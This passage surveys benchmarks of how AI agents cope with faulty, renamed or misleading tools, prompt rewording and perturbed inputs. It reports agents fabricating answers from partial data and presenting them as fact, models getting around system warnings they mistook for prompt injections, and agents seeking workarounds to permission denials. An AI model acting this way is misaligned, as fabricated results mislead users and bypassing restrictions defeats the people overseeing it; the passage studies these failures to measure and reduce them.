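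OpenAI has seen signs that its own models are too suspicious. In a test of whether agents respect warnings in the systems they work on, it reports that GPT-6 Sol got around restrictions in 28% of cases at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 34% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the models sometimes mistook the obstacles in its tests for prompt injections, and it treats this as a reason to be cautious about the results. But an agent doing real work could make the same mistake and dismiss a genuine warning as an attack.

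## RoTBench and ToolRobustBench: tools that are mislabelled or fail

Attackers can use tools to deliver prompt injections to an agent, but tools also go wrong without an attacker. Developers rename functions, services time out, and databases return only some of the rows.

Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel Friday's flight to Denver. The agent takes five steps, and an ordinary fault can affect any of them.

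| Step | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Read the descriptions of the available tools | A developer has renamed the cancellation function "svc_114" |
| Choose a tool | A new function for cancelling hotel rooms has almost the same description |
| Fill in the tool's arguments (the values it needs, such as a booking number) | The customer has two bookings on Friday |
| Read the result | The reply leaves out whether the cancellation went through |
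| Decide what to do next | The function times out |

### RoTBench: unhelpful names

*RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that Ni and colleagues list for tool use, covers the first three steps. It took 105 user requests and changed the names of the tools and arguments that a model could use to answer them, though the descriptions still said what each tool did. The table shows how often GPT-4 and people chose the right tool.

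| Environment | What changes | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 80.0% | 88.6% |
| Slight | Names have extra, missing or wrong characters | 77.1% | 88.6% |
| Medium | Names are reversed or random strings | 84.3% | 88.6% |
| Heavy | Tools swap names, or arguments swap names and new ones appear | 60.0% | 85.7% |
| Union | One change to tool names and one to arguments | 58.1% | 85.7% |

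RoTBench scores three stages: choosing the tool, identifying its arguments and filling in their values. A model gets credit for a stage only if it got the earlier ones right. The paper's abstract reports that GPT-4's overall "performance" fell from 80.00 to 58.10, but those figures cover only the choice of tool. GPT-4 chose the right tool for 84 of the 105 requests in the clean environment and 61 in the noisiest. It got the whole call right for only 42 (40.00%) and 32 (30.48%). People's score for the whole call fell from 74.29% to 71.43%.

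GPT-4 did better with random names than with slightly misspelt ones, because it tended to correct the misspellings. Given a tool named "predOict_aTge", it called "predict_age", which did not exist. Such corrections caused 29% of its tool-selection errors in the slight environment. In a real product, the software could report that no such tool exists and let the model try again, but RoTBench scores only the first attempt.

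The heavy environment is less realistic, since few developers would give a cancellation function a weather function's name. It makes more sense as a test of whether a model relies on a tool's description or its name.

Ye and colleagues also trained a small Llama 2 model on examples with noisy tool names. The noisy examples helped, since the same model trained without them scored lower on average and varied more. They also argue that the trained model was steadier than GPT-4, because its scores on complete calls differed by 14.76 points between its best and worst environments, compared with 20.95 for GPT-4. But GPT-4's range is wide partly because it did unusually well with random names. From the clean environment to the noisiest, the trained model's score fell from 42.86% to 28.57%, a larger drop than GPT-4's.

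### ToolRobustBench: faults at every step

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) extended this kind of test to the results and errors that tools return. In one task, a user wants to travel from a hotel to an expo by metro and asks for the route, not just the travel time. The correct tool calculates a route from an origin, a destination and a means of transport, and returns a 9 km journey that takes 22 minutes. Another tool takes the same arguments but is meant for estimating travel time, so the model has to notice that the user wants a route.

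The benchmark has 14 subtypes of fault in four families, each at three levels of severity. The examples below show how each family could affect the metro task. The scores are averages over seven models, and a score of 1 means success every time.

| Family | Subtypes | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | Changed names, vaguer descriptions, similar neighbouring tools | The route tool has a code for a name | 0.918 |
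| User intent | Indirect, incomplete, distracting or contradictory requests | The user first mentions a taxi | 0.773 |
| Runtime state | Unavailable services, conflicting attempts, unclear error messages | An old reply and a new one disagree | 0.688 |
| Returned results | Rearranged, missing, corrupted or competing data | The reply omits the distance | 0.455 |

The average fell from 0.979 without faults to 0.869 with light faults, 0.724 with medium ones and 0.491 with heavy ones. The 15,456 instances are model responses, not separate test cases. Each model gave 192 responses to clean tasks and 2,016 to perturbed ones.

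Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score on faulty results, at 0.568. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the second-highest score on changed interfaces (0.958) but the lowest on faulty results (0.319). A test of renamed tools, such as RoTBench, would therefore have missed its main weakness.

### Tracing a wrong argument to a wrong tool

The visible error in a failed tool call may have started at an earlier step. Suppose the route tool's name has been replaced with a code, and the model picks a document search instead, entering the phrase "metro from hotel to expo". The scoring program checks for an origin, a destination and a means of transport, so the visible error is a wrong argument. Telling the model to fill in arguments more carefully would not help, because it has chosen a tool that needs different ones.

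ToolRobustBench traces the failure with fixed rules rather than an LLM judge:

1. Record the visible error, here a wrong argument.
2. Check whether the fault under test could have caused that error indirectly. A changed tool name could, by leading the model to the wrong tool.
3. If so, go back to the earliest step that could explain the error and record it as the source.

The program therefore records the wrong tool choice as the source of the failure and the wrong argument as its consequence. It identified tool choice as the source of 89.1% of failures with changed interfaces and 89.9% of failures with unclear requests.

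Zheng and colleagues tested the method by checking whether correcting the recorded source of each of 98 failures would have fixed the outcome. It would have in 71 cases, but 48 of those involved only one error, so correcting it was bound to work. The 28 failures in which one error had led to another are more informative, and the correction would have fixed 23 of them. It would have fixed none of the 22 failures with several independent errors.

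They also tried two remedies on GPT-5.4-mini. When asked to reason step by step about arguments, it still completed 21 of 30 tasks with unclear requests, which fits the diagnosis that those failures began with the choice of tool. Adding clear aliases beside the changed tool names raised its score from 21 to 30 out of 30, which is less surprising because the aliases largely undo the fault.

The tracing is less convincing for runtime faults. In 63.8% of those failures, the visible error differed from the recorded source. Zheng and colleagues suggest that runtime errors expose earlier mistakes in choosing tools or arguments. But the program recorded a runtime failure as the source in 97.6% of cases, so earlier mistakes can explain very few of them.

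### Results with missing data

Missing data was by far the hardest of the 14 subtypes, with an average score of 0.142. Some of those tasks may have been impossible. A human reviewer checked 60 of them and judged the answer at least partly recoverable from the faulty result in every light case but only 35% of the heavy ones. Only one of the 48 heavy cases was solved by any model.

The scoring program still checks for the original answer in these cases, so an agent that sensibly reported the missing data would fail. The model also has to answer after seeing the faulty result, whereas a real agent could often call the tool again. Leaving out this subtype raises the average for returned results from 0.455 to about 0.56. That is still the lowest average of the four families, so impossible tasks explain only part of the weakness.

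A study with a different design also found that agents handle incomplete data badly. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine types of fault. They separated wrong answers that an agent presented as fact from honest failures, in which it reported a problem or gave no result. These are some of the outcomes over all four agents:

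| Fault | Correct | Fabricated answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. The tool's reply did not indicate that rows were missing, and the agent did not check. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call no more than once.

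The 38.3% figure may be too low, because the partial-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered. Success rates also don't measure how often agents fabricate answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 were correct in 62.9% and 67.6% of all faulted runs, but Claude Haiku fabricated answers in 19.0% and DeepSeek in 5.5%.

Kaynar and colleagues reduced fabricated answers by adding a monitor that checks answers against the tools' outputs. It combines a stronger language model with simple programs, which test whether the figures in an answer appear in the data or follow from it. Fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct ones rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. The monitor can miss errors caused by incomplete data, since a correct sum of half the rows still agrees with the data the agent received.

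### Several faults at once

Real faults can coincide, so Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs of subtypes. For each pair, they compared the score under both faults with the lower of the two single-fault scores.

| Severity | Both faults | Lower single-fault score | Average of the two single-fault scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.448 | 0.621 | 0.754 |
| Heavy | 0.200 | 0.292 | 0.507 |

They conclude that single-fault results do not predict the effect of a combination. The lower of the two single-fault scores is a poor predictor of the combined score, but it would be even if the faults did not interact. A model that succeeds 90% of the time under one fault and 60% under another should succeed about 54% of the time under both, if the faults are independent. Multiplying the averages in the table in the same way predicts about 0.55 at medium severity and 0.21 at heavy severity. The heavy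 result of 0.200 is close to this prediction, while the medium result is clearly worse.

The effect of a particular pair of faults is harder to predict. Models scored especially low when confusingly similar tools were combined with competing results, perhaps because difficulty choosing a tool also makes it harder to identify the right result. But when vague tool descriptions were combined with a distracting request, both at heavy severity, the score was 0.114 above the lower of the two single-fault scores. Each model was tested on only 16 tasks for each pair and severity, so some of this variation is chance.

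### When to retry and when to stop

A misspelt request for a cancellation still calls for a cancellation, but a fault in a tool can change what the agent ought to do. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, distinguish four kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Correct next action | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | Repeat the same call | The booking service is overloaded |
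| Fixable | Correct the value named in the error and call again | The date is in the wrong format |
| Unrecoverable | Stop and tell the user | The agent has no permission to cancel this ticket |
| Ambiguous | Depends on the context | The booking cannot be found |

A timeout usually belongs in the first row, but it does not prove that the action failed. The airline may have cancelled the flight and lost only the confirmation. If the agent was buying a ticket, a second call could buy another one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore counts a retry as justified only if there is proof that the first call did not run, or if the service can recognise a repeat. A service can do this with an idempotency key, an identifier the agent sends with both calls so that the service acts only once.

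Whether GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key depended on how the prompt described a second, irrelevant key. It reused the correct one in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the other an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". The larger GPT-5.6 Sol got all 40 right. Prompt robustness and tool-use robustness overlap here, since a change of wording could cause a customer to pay twice.

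Models seem better at classifying errors than at acting on them. In ToolRobustBench, they were right 94.9% of the time about whether a failed call was worth retrying, but recovered the right final result only 73.8% of the time. Woo and colleagues tested smaller open models. After a temporary error, five of the six with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did.

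They then added a note that described the error and stated the correct action. Its position mattered, because some Llama models often failed to stop after an unrecoverable error if the software had removed the failed call from the conversation, but not if it kept the call and put the note in a new user message. On ToolMaze, a public benchmark, this second arrangement raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark.

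Benchmarks differ on what an agent should do after a permission denial. In ToolRobustBench, the expected behaviour is normally not to retry. Kaynar and colleagues give every task another route to the answer and count a valid workaround as correct. A user might welcome a workaround, but an agent that looks for another way to reach a forbidden file could also be bypassing a deliberate restriction.

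### AgentRobustBench: the parts of a decision process

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes a model's first tool call fail and treats the fault as temporary. It gives credit only for another correct call, even after a permission error, so an agent that stops and tells the user it has no access scores zero.

Permission errors are one of the benchmark's 22 types of fault. Zhou and colleagues sort these types using a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decision-making under incomplete information. In this model, an agent receives observations and chooses among actions. Each action earns a reward and causes a transition, which is a change in the state of the world. The benchmark applies faults to 199 short tasks from five earlier benchmarks, including RoTBench. The table gives the typical drop over 21 models, most of them open models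 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

| Part of the process | Faults | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typing errors, reworded requests and tool descriptions | Under 5 |
| Action | Extra tools with the same name or a similar function | 10 to 20 |
| Reward | Misleading signs of a tool's cost or speed | About 40 |
| Transition | The first call returns an error | About 30 |

In a typical reward fault, a decoy tool has "Fast" or "Budget" in its name, but its description lists a longer response time or a higher cost. Models often chose the decoy because of its name. The label "reward" is imprecise, because the fault changes text that the agent reads and so also changes its observations. The drops for action and reward faults are approximate, because the clean score includes tasks from one of the five source benchmarks that contributed none to those two categories.

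Larger models were not reliably more robust. LoopTool-32B had a higher clean score than LoopTool-8B but lost more points under both reward faults (50.9 against 42.9) and transition faults (39.6 against 29.6).

Zhou and colleagues then tried domain randomisation, a method from robotics in which developers vary the training conditions so widely that the real world is less likely to be unfamiliar. They took an existing method for training a model to use tools through rewards, and replaced its roughly 4,000 clean examples with perturbed ones. These covered observation, action and reward faults but no transition faults. The results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model were:

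| Version | Clean score | Drop, reward faults | Drop, transition faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.8% | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Trained on clean examples | 63.8% | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| Trained on perturbed examples | 64.3% | 33.1 | 23.1 |

Perturbed training reduced the drop from transition faults by 8.4 points, or 27%, compared with clean training, although the model had never seen such faults in training. Zhou and colleagues call this their most surprising finding and attribute it to greater persistence. The model gave up without making another call in about 240 failures, down from 380, and made a wrong call in about 460, up from 428.

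The first row of the table makes the result less striking. Clean training had increased the drop from transition faults by 7.8 points, and perturbed training only returned it to its original level. The improvement on reward faults is more convincing, because the original model was just as weak as the one trained on clean examples. Greater persistence helps after a timeout, but after a real permission denial the agent would keep trying when it should stop, a problem that this benchmark cannot detect.

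### Bench2Robust: retry, switch or stop

If faults occur at random, an agent that always retries may succeed by luck, and one that sensibly tries another tool may fail because that one breaks too. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes in advance what each task requires. In some tasks, the original tool will eventually work. In others, it stays blocked, but another tool can do the same job. In the rest, every route is blocked, and the agent should stop and hand the problem to a person.

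Chen and colleagues added faults to customer-service tasks, mostly from a successor to *τ-bench*, and to a set of function-calling tasks. Scores fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. The tests were severe, with a 40% chance of a fault on each call and at most five faults per task. When they lowered that chance to 5%, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters passed 53.2% of retail tasks, about 11 points below its score without faults. By contrast, Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists agents that kept 97% to 100% of their accuracy when tools failed.

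Chen and colleagues tested two remedies on the same Qwen model. One is a "recovery memory", text in the prompt that lists alternative tools, rules for retrying and stopping, and how often past attempts recovered from each error. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks with faults and earns a reward for completing them. The table shows results on 402 tasks not in the training data.

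| Version | Passed without faults | Passed with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| With recovery memory | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| With training | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| With both | 63.9% | 40.8% |

The memory helped more than the training and needed no change to the model. However, after each task it received feedback from the benchmark on whether the agent had succeeded, which a real product might lack. In a separate comparison that included the training tasks, a fixed version without this feedback still provided most of the gain, raising the pass rate from 23.2% to 37.8%, compared with 41.6% with feedback.

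The memory worked best for explicit errors, since a list of recovery options is little use to an agent that does not know anything has gone wrong. The memory raised the pass rate by 20.0 points for timeouts and 25.0 points for server errors, but lowered it by 4.6 points when a tool silently returned a wrong fact.

Even so, the original model passed more tasks with silent faults (21% to 34%) than with explicit errors (6% to 15%), the opposite of what one would expect from ToolRobustBench. This is probably because an explicit error in Bench2Robust stops the tool from acting, while a silent fault lets it act and changes only the reply. If the agent cancels the right flight but receives a garbled confirmation, the booking database is still correct. In ToolRobustBench, the agent itself has to give the correct result.

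The order of difficulty changes again in ToolBench-X. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on its 1,106 tasks. Each task left at least one route to the right answer, and agents could call a tool again or check another source. Of the five types of fault, results in an unexpected format, which still contained the answer, were the easiest, with an average success rate of 58%. The hardest were cases where the software between the agent and the tool dropped or altered the arguments, at 26%. The best model completed 51.3% of the tasks, and many of the failed tasks succeeded when models were given hints about how to recover.

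Bench2Robust does not show whether agents stop when they should. The benchmarks it builds on give no credit for stopping, so Chen and colleagues used the impossible tasks in training but scored only tasks that the agent could still complete. They also gave no reward for stopping correctly, to avoid teaching the model to give up too soon.

### Tools that change after release

Some changes to tools are permanent and deliberate. A company may rename a field or add a function after it has tested its agent. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, call this interface drift and tested three kinds of it on Qwen3.5-9B, using 300 requests from conversations:

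| Change | Drop (points) |
|---|---|
| Descriptions include outdated examples or marketing language | 1.3 |
| Arguments have new names or a new order | 0.7 |
| The agent can also see a similar but wrong tool | 4.7 |
| All three | 5.0 |

The small effect of new descriptions and argument names agrees with ToolRobustBench, where changed interfaces hurt performance least. Adding a tool hurt performance most, but each original request came with exactly one tool, so the model didn't have to choose between tools until the testers added another. Most real agents already have to make that choice, so one more tool might make less difference to them.

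Chattopadhyay and colleagues also built a repair step that needs no training. A program checks each call against the tool's current requirements. If the call is invalid, the program sends the model a message identifying the exact error and prompts it to try again. This raised accuracy after drift from 71.7% to 81.3% on the conversational requests, and from 58.0% to 80.5% on a second set with larger changes. Repeating the request without the error message raised accuracy by only 1 or 2 points, so most of the gain came from the message. The repair also fixed some calls that the model had got wrong before the drift, and broke none that had been right all along.

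The program cannot detect a call that is valid but wrong, such as one that cancels a hotel room instead of a flight but has every field filled in properly. On the conversational requests, it missed only two of the 22 failures caused by drift, and in both an argument had the wrong value. The repair also depends on the model naming a tool. Llama-4-Scout often left the name out, and the repair fixed only one of the 11 failures that drift had caused on the second set. There was little to repair for GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 84.0% under the same changes.

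## Two studies that test agents under several kinds of change

Renaming a tool's arguments lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by less than a point in the tests of interface drift, while word-level edits lowered GPT-5's by more than 9 points in Brittlebench. This doesn't show that changes in wording affect models more than changes in tools, because the two tests used different models, tasks and scoring rules. A developer can find out which change lowers scores more by applying both to the same model, with the same tasks and scoring rules.

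Gupta (2026) tried this on a small scale in *ReliabilityBench*, combining reworded requests with tool faults and running each combination twice. Over 20 tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with the most heavily altered wording. Each figure comes from 160 runs, so the difference is 14 runs. Two larger studies from 2026 cover newer models and more kinds of change.

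### The Princeton reliability study

In a study published at the machine-learning conference ICML, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require steps such as browsing the web, reading a spreadsheet or running code, and the answer must match a reference almost exactly. The second is the airline part of *τ-bench*. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

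Each agent first attempted every task five times without any change. It then faced three kinds of perturbation:

- GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways, imitating hurried users with abbreviations, typing errors and unfinished sentences.
- Each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
- Tools presented the same information differently, for example "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", and some of their parameters had new names.

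The study gives a separate robustness score for each kind of change (prompt, fault and environment), using the same formula:

robustness = min(accuracy after the change ÷ accuracy before it, 1)

This is the retention ratio capped at 1. If rewording raises an agent's accuracy from 60% to 66%, the ratio is 1.1 but the score is 1, so the score does not show the improvement.

Such improvements are plausible. One sample question in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks for the population of Paris, which saves the agent two steps.

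The cap also pulls averages down. Suppose a change has no real effect, and chance alone gives two agents ratios of 1.08 and 0.92. Their average is 1, but capping the first ratio at 1 lowers the average to 0.96. An average slightly below 1 is therefore weak evidence that a change did harm.

None of these changes comes from an attacker, so an agent could score 1 on all three measures and still obey an instruction planted in a web page.

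### Consistency over identical runs

The five unchanged runs measure consistency rather than robustness. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². The table compares outcome consistency with pass^2 (both of two tries succeed) and pass@2 (at least one does).

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency | pass^2 | pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
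| 5 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect score for consistency and zero for pass^2. A developer may find consistency useful because predictable failures are easier to plan around, but a customer who needs a flight cancelled will care more about pass^k.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones were not reliably better. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Some of the smaller models' consistency may also come from failing the same tasks every time. The agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order.

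These results may be slightly optimistic. Where a model allowed it, the team turned off random sampling, so most of the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. A product that uses random sampling would probably vary more.

### High scores for faults, mixed scores for wording

Fault and environment robustness were close to 1 for most models, but prompt robustness varied widely. When the wording changed, most frontier models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA.

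Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive because agents handled technical failures but not casual phrasing. They suggest that the tasks explain the difference between the two benchmarks. An airline request allows only a few sensible tool calls, so a slight misreading does limited harm. A misread GAIA question can send the agent to the wrong web pages, and every later step builds on that mistake.

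The rewritten questions may also be part of the cause. The team told GPT-4o to preserve all the information and discarded very short versions, but the paper describes no check that the remaining versions kept every detail. If a new version omitted the unit for the answer, for example, GAIA's strict scoring would penalise the agent.

The study's overall robustness score is the average of the three ratios. An agent with ratios of 1 for faults, 1 for environment and 0.7 for prompts would get a high score of 0.9, despite a weakness on prompts that is serious for a product with casual users.

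### Why ToolRobustBench gives much lower scores

The average scores that Zheng and colleagues reported for ToolRobustBench correspond to retention ratios of about 0.70 for runtime faults and 0.46 for faulty results, both far below the Princeton scores. The two studies' results are closer for altered interfaces, where ToolRobustBench's ratio is 0.94.

The main reason is probably that few faults reached the agents in the Princeton study. The paper describes the agent as retrying failed calls, but in its pseudocode the testing software retries them, up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Since a fault occurs in 20% of calls, only about 2.1% of calls return a fault to the agent.

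At that rate, an agent that makes ten calls has an 81% chance of encountering no faults, so even an agent that can't recover from faults would keep about 81% of its successes on such tasks. ToolRobustBench, by contrast, puts a fault in every perturbed case.

How visible a fault is also matters. About 90% of the Princeton faults were explicit errors, such as timeouts, server errors and refused connections. The other 10% were partial, malformed or empty results, which reached the agent in about 0.2% of calls. Many of ToolRobustBench's faulty results look like normal replies, and the model gets no warning that they may be wrong.

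*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the ToolMaze benchmark to isolate the effect of whether a tool's errors are visible. Each model gets the same 400 tasks with either visible errors or silent ones, such as a plausible reply that contains a wrong value. The table shows success rates when the error affects only the first call, so calling the tool again would fix either kind. In the last column, the prompt also warns the model about possible failures.

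| Model | No fault | Visible error | Silent error | Silent error, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00% | 49.00% | 5.75% | 27.75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25% | 59.75% | 6.75% | 43.25% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75% | 60.00% | 8.00% | 14.75% |

Silent errors were far more damaging on the same tasks. The warning helped all three models, so some of their failures came from not checking for errors rather than from being unable to recover. With the warning, Claude also succeeded in 75.50% of tasks with a visible error, close to its score without faults.

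Without a warning, even the visible errors lowered Claude's score by 28 points, which suggests that agents have not mastered technical failures. The drop is consistent with the explanation that the Princeton agents rarely encountered such failures, since ToolMaze places its faults on tools that the agent needs.

The number of steps probably explains less. The Princeton agents could call a tool again or look elsewhere, unlike the models in ToolRobustBench. But ToolMaze's tasks also allow retries and typically take 5 to 11 calls, and extra steps help little if an agent doesn't notice the problem.

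The benchmarks also define success differently. After a runtime fault, ToolRobustBench requires the model to give the right final result and to identify whether the call succeeded, whether to retry and what kind of failure occurred. *τ-bench* requires none of these judgements. The extra requirements have a modest effect, since models gave the right final result only about 5 points more often than they met all the requirements.

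*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* argues that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a clear definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence. By that standard, the Princeton result supports the narrow claim that most agents keep most of their accuracy when about one call in fifty returns an error, usually a visible one. It does not show that they can handle misleading data.

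### AgentPerturb: changes to what the agent knows

Most of the Princeton changes alter the form of the information but not its content. AgentPerturb, which Xu and colleagues released in October 2026, removes information, adds irrelevant material or makes something false. The team tested ten frontier models on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which involves working across several applications.

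Each clean task has 12 perturbed versions, one for each of three kinds of change in each of four places: the user's message, the written procedures, the earlier conversation and the tool descriptions. Each model attempts 300 perturbed tasks per benchmark. The agent can recover missing information by asking a simulated user.

In one banking task, the agent has to calculate how much value an acquisition adds to the buyer. The market values the buyer at 17.1 times its annual earnings, and the buyer pays 4.5 times earnings for a company that earns $466 million. The correct answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or $5,871.6 million.

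The perturbed version removes the figure 17.1 from notes carried over from an earlier conversation. The figure still appears twice in a slide deck the agent can open, but the agent neither found it there nor asked the user. It calculated 4.5 × 466 and reported $2,097 million, the price of the acquisition rather than the value it adds.

### Which changes hurt most

In Xu and colleagues' full breakdown for five models, the most harmful change depended on the tasks. On APEX-Agents, changes to the written procedures did the most damage, and redundant information hurt more than missing or incorrect information, though several combinations were almost equally harmful. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's message did much more harm than any other change. A company therefore can't assume that an agent's main weakness on one kind of work will be its main weakness on another.

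The comparison is harder to interpret for changes to the earlier conversation. APEX-Agents has no earlier conversations, so a language model generated them. If the clean version of a task had no earlier conversation, the drop in performance includes the effect of adding one as well as the effect of the error in it.

Small changes to tools could do more harm than large ones. For Hunyuan-3-High, a false tool description lowered the success rate by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 and adding a fake one by 4.3. These figures come from very few tasks. False descriptions caused a net loss of four successes in 19 tasks, and removing tools caused a net loss of one in 19. But the pattern fits ToolMaze's results, since a missing tool is easy to notice and a false description produces no error message.

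Agents rarely said that anything was wrong. The team read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after succeeding on the clean version. In 27 of them, the model never expressed doubt about a value or conclusion, and it didn't suspect in any of the 30 that someone had altered its inputs. The most common mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a false value and use it in later steps. Because the team examined only failures, these runs can't show how often doubt leads to recovery.

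Success rates also don't measure the extra work an agent does to recover. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average under perturbation, although the median barely changed. A few runs became extremely long, so a company would mainly see occasional large bills or delays.

### Equal clean scores, unequal losses

All ten models scored lower under perturbation on both benchmarks, but the size of the drop varied widely. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max had the same clean score on APEX-Agents, yet Qwen3.8-Max's score fell almost three times as much.

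| Model and benchmark | Clean score | Perturbed score | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-3-High, APEX-Agents | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, APEX-Agents | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% |
| Hunyuan-3-High, Toolathlon | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, Toolathlon | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |

The clean scores are less certain than they look, because each comes from a single run of 25 tasks. If Qwen's clean score had been 54 instead of 64, its loss would have been 33%, still about twice Hunyuan's. The perturbed scores rest on 300 runs each and are nearly 18 points apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. (Some of the team work at Tencent, which makes Hunyuan.)

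On Toolathlon, Hunyuan lost the larger share. Those percentages are very noisy, since clean scores of 16 and 12 mean the models completed only four and three tasks. Still, they give no sign that Hunyuan's advantage carries over to Toolathlon.

A model chosen for its high clean score could perform much worse under perturbation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score on APEX-Agents, at 88.0, but fell to 47.0 under perturbation, which put it seventh of the ten models. GPT-5.6 Sol fell only from 85.5 to 80.6.

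### Repeated runs and varied prompts together

Xu and colleagues ran each task once, so any single failure could have come from the perturbation or from ordinary variation between runs. Repeating every version of a task helps separate these two causes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this in November in *Humanity's First Exam*, using elementary questions such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models had no tools and answered in a single turn.

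The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related prompts, and the team ran each prompt six times on 18 models. The main score, family pass^4, estimates the chance that a model answers all four prompts correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total:

family pass^4 = the product of the four prompts' pass^4 scores

Suppose a model makes one mistake in the 24 answers for a family. The prompt with the mistake has five correct answers out of six, so its pass^4 is 5/15, or one third. The other three prompts score 1, so the family also scores one third. This makes the measure much stricter than reliable@k in IFEval++, which uses one answer per prompt.

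| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Small differences on a single try became large ones over 16 tries. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind over 16. Refusals account for 4.4 points of Opus's shortfall.

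Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model never answered correctly, and half from prompts that it answered correctly only some of the time, though the split varies between models. Astra's first three scores are almost identical, so its results varied very little between runs. It failed about 2% of the prompts, or roughly 11 of the 544, almost every time. Luna was much less consistent. Its rate of succeeding at least once in four tries was more than 24 points higher than its rate of succeeding every time.

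Failing one prompt only weakly predicted failure on the others in its family. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had just one problem prompt, and different models tended to fail the same one. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three prompts caused few errors. A small change can therefore make a question harder for models in general, even when people see it as the same task.

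Kelly and colleagues conclude that frontier models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because the best models solved nearly every family at least once in 16 tries. This result does not fully support the conclusion, because a model would pass the test even if it always answered one of the four prompts in a family correctly and never the other three. Astra's results suggest that it lacked the ability to answer some prompts.

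The team kept only prompts that had caused at least one error in a panel of earlier models, much as AdvGLUE kept sentences that had fooled its target models, so these scores don't estimate everyday reliability either. Most of the prompts also include images, and errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. On text alone, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on family pass^4.

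Family pass^4 also has no human score for comparison. People working alone and without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, compared with Astra's 97.8% on a single try. Kelly and colleagues attribute all of the people's mistakes to human error rather than unclear questions. But each person answered a question only once and never saw its variants, so nobody knows how often a person would get all 16 right.

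## Whether the benchmarks measure different properties

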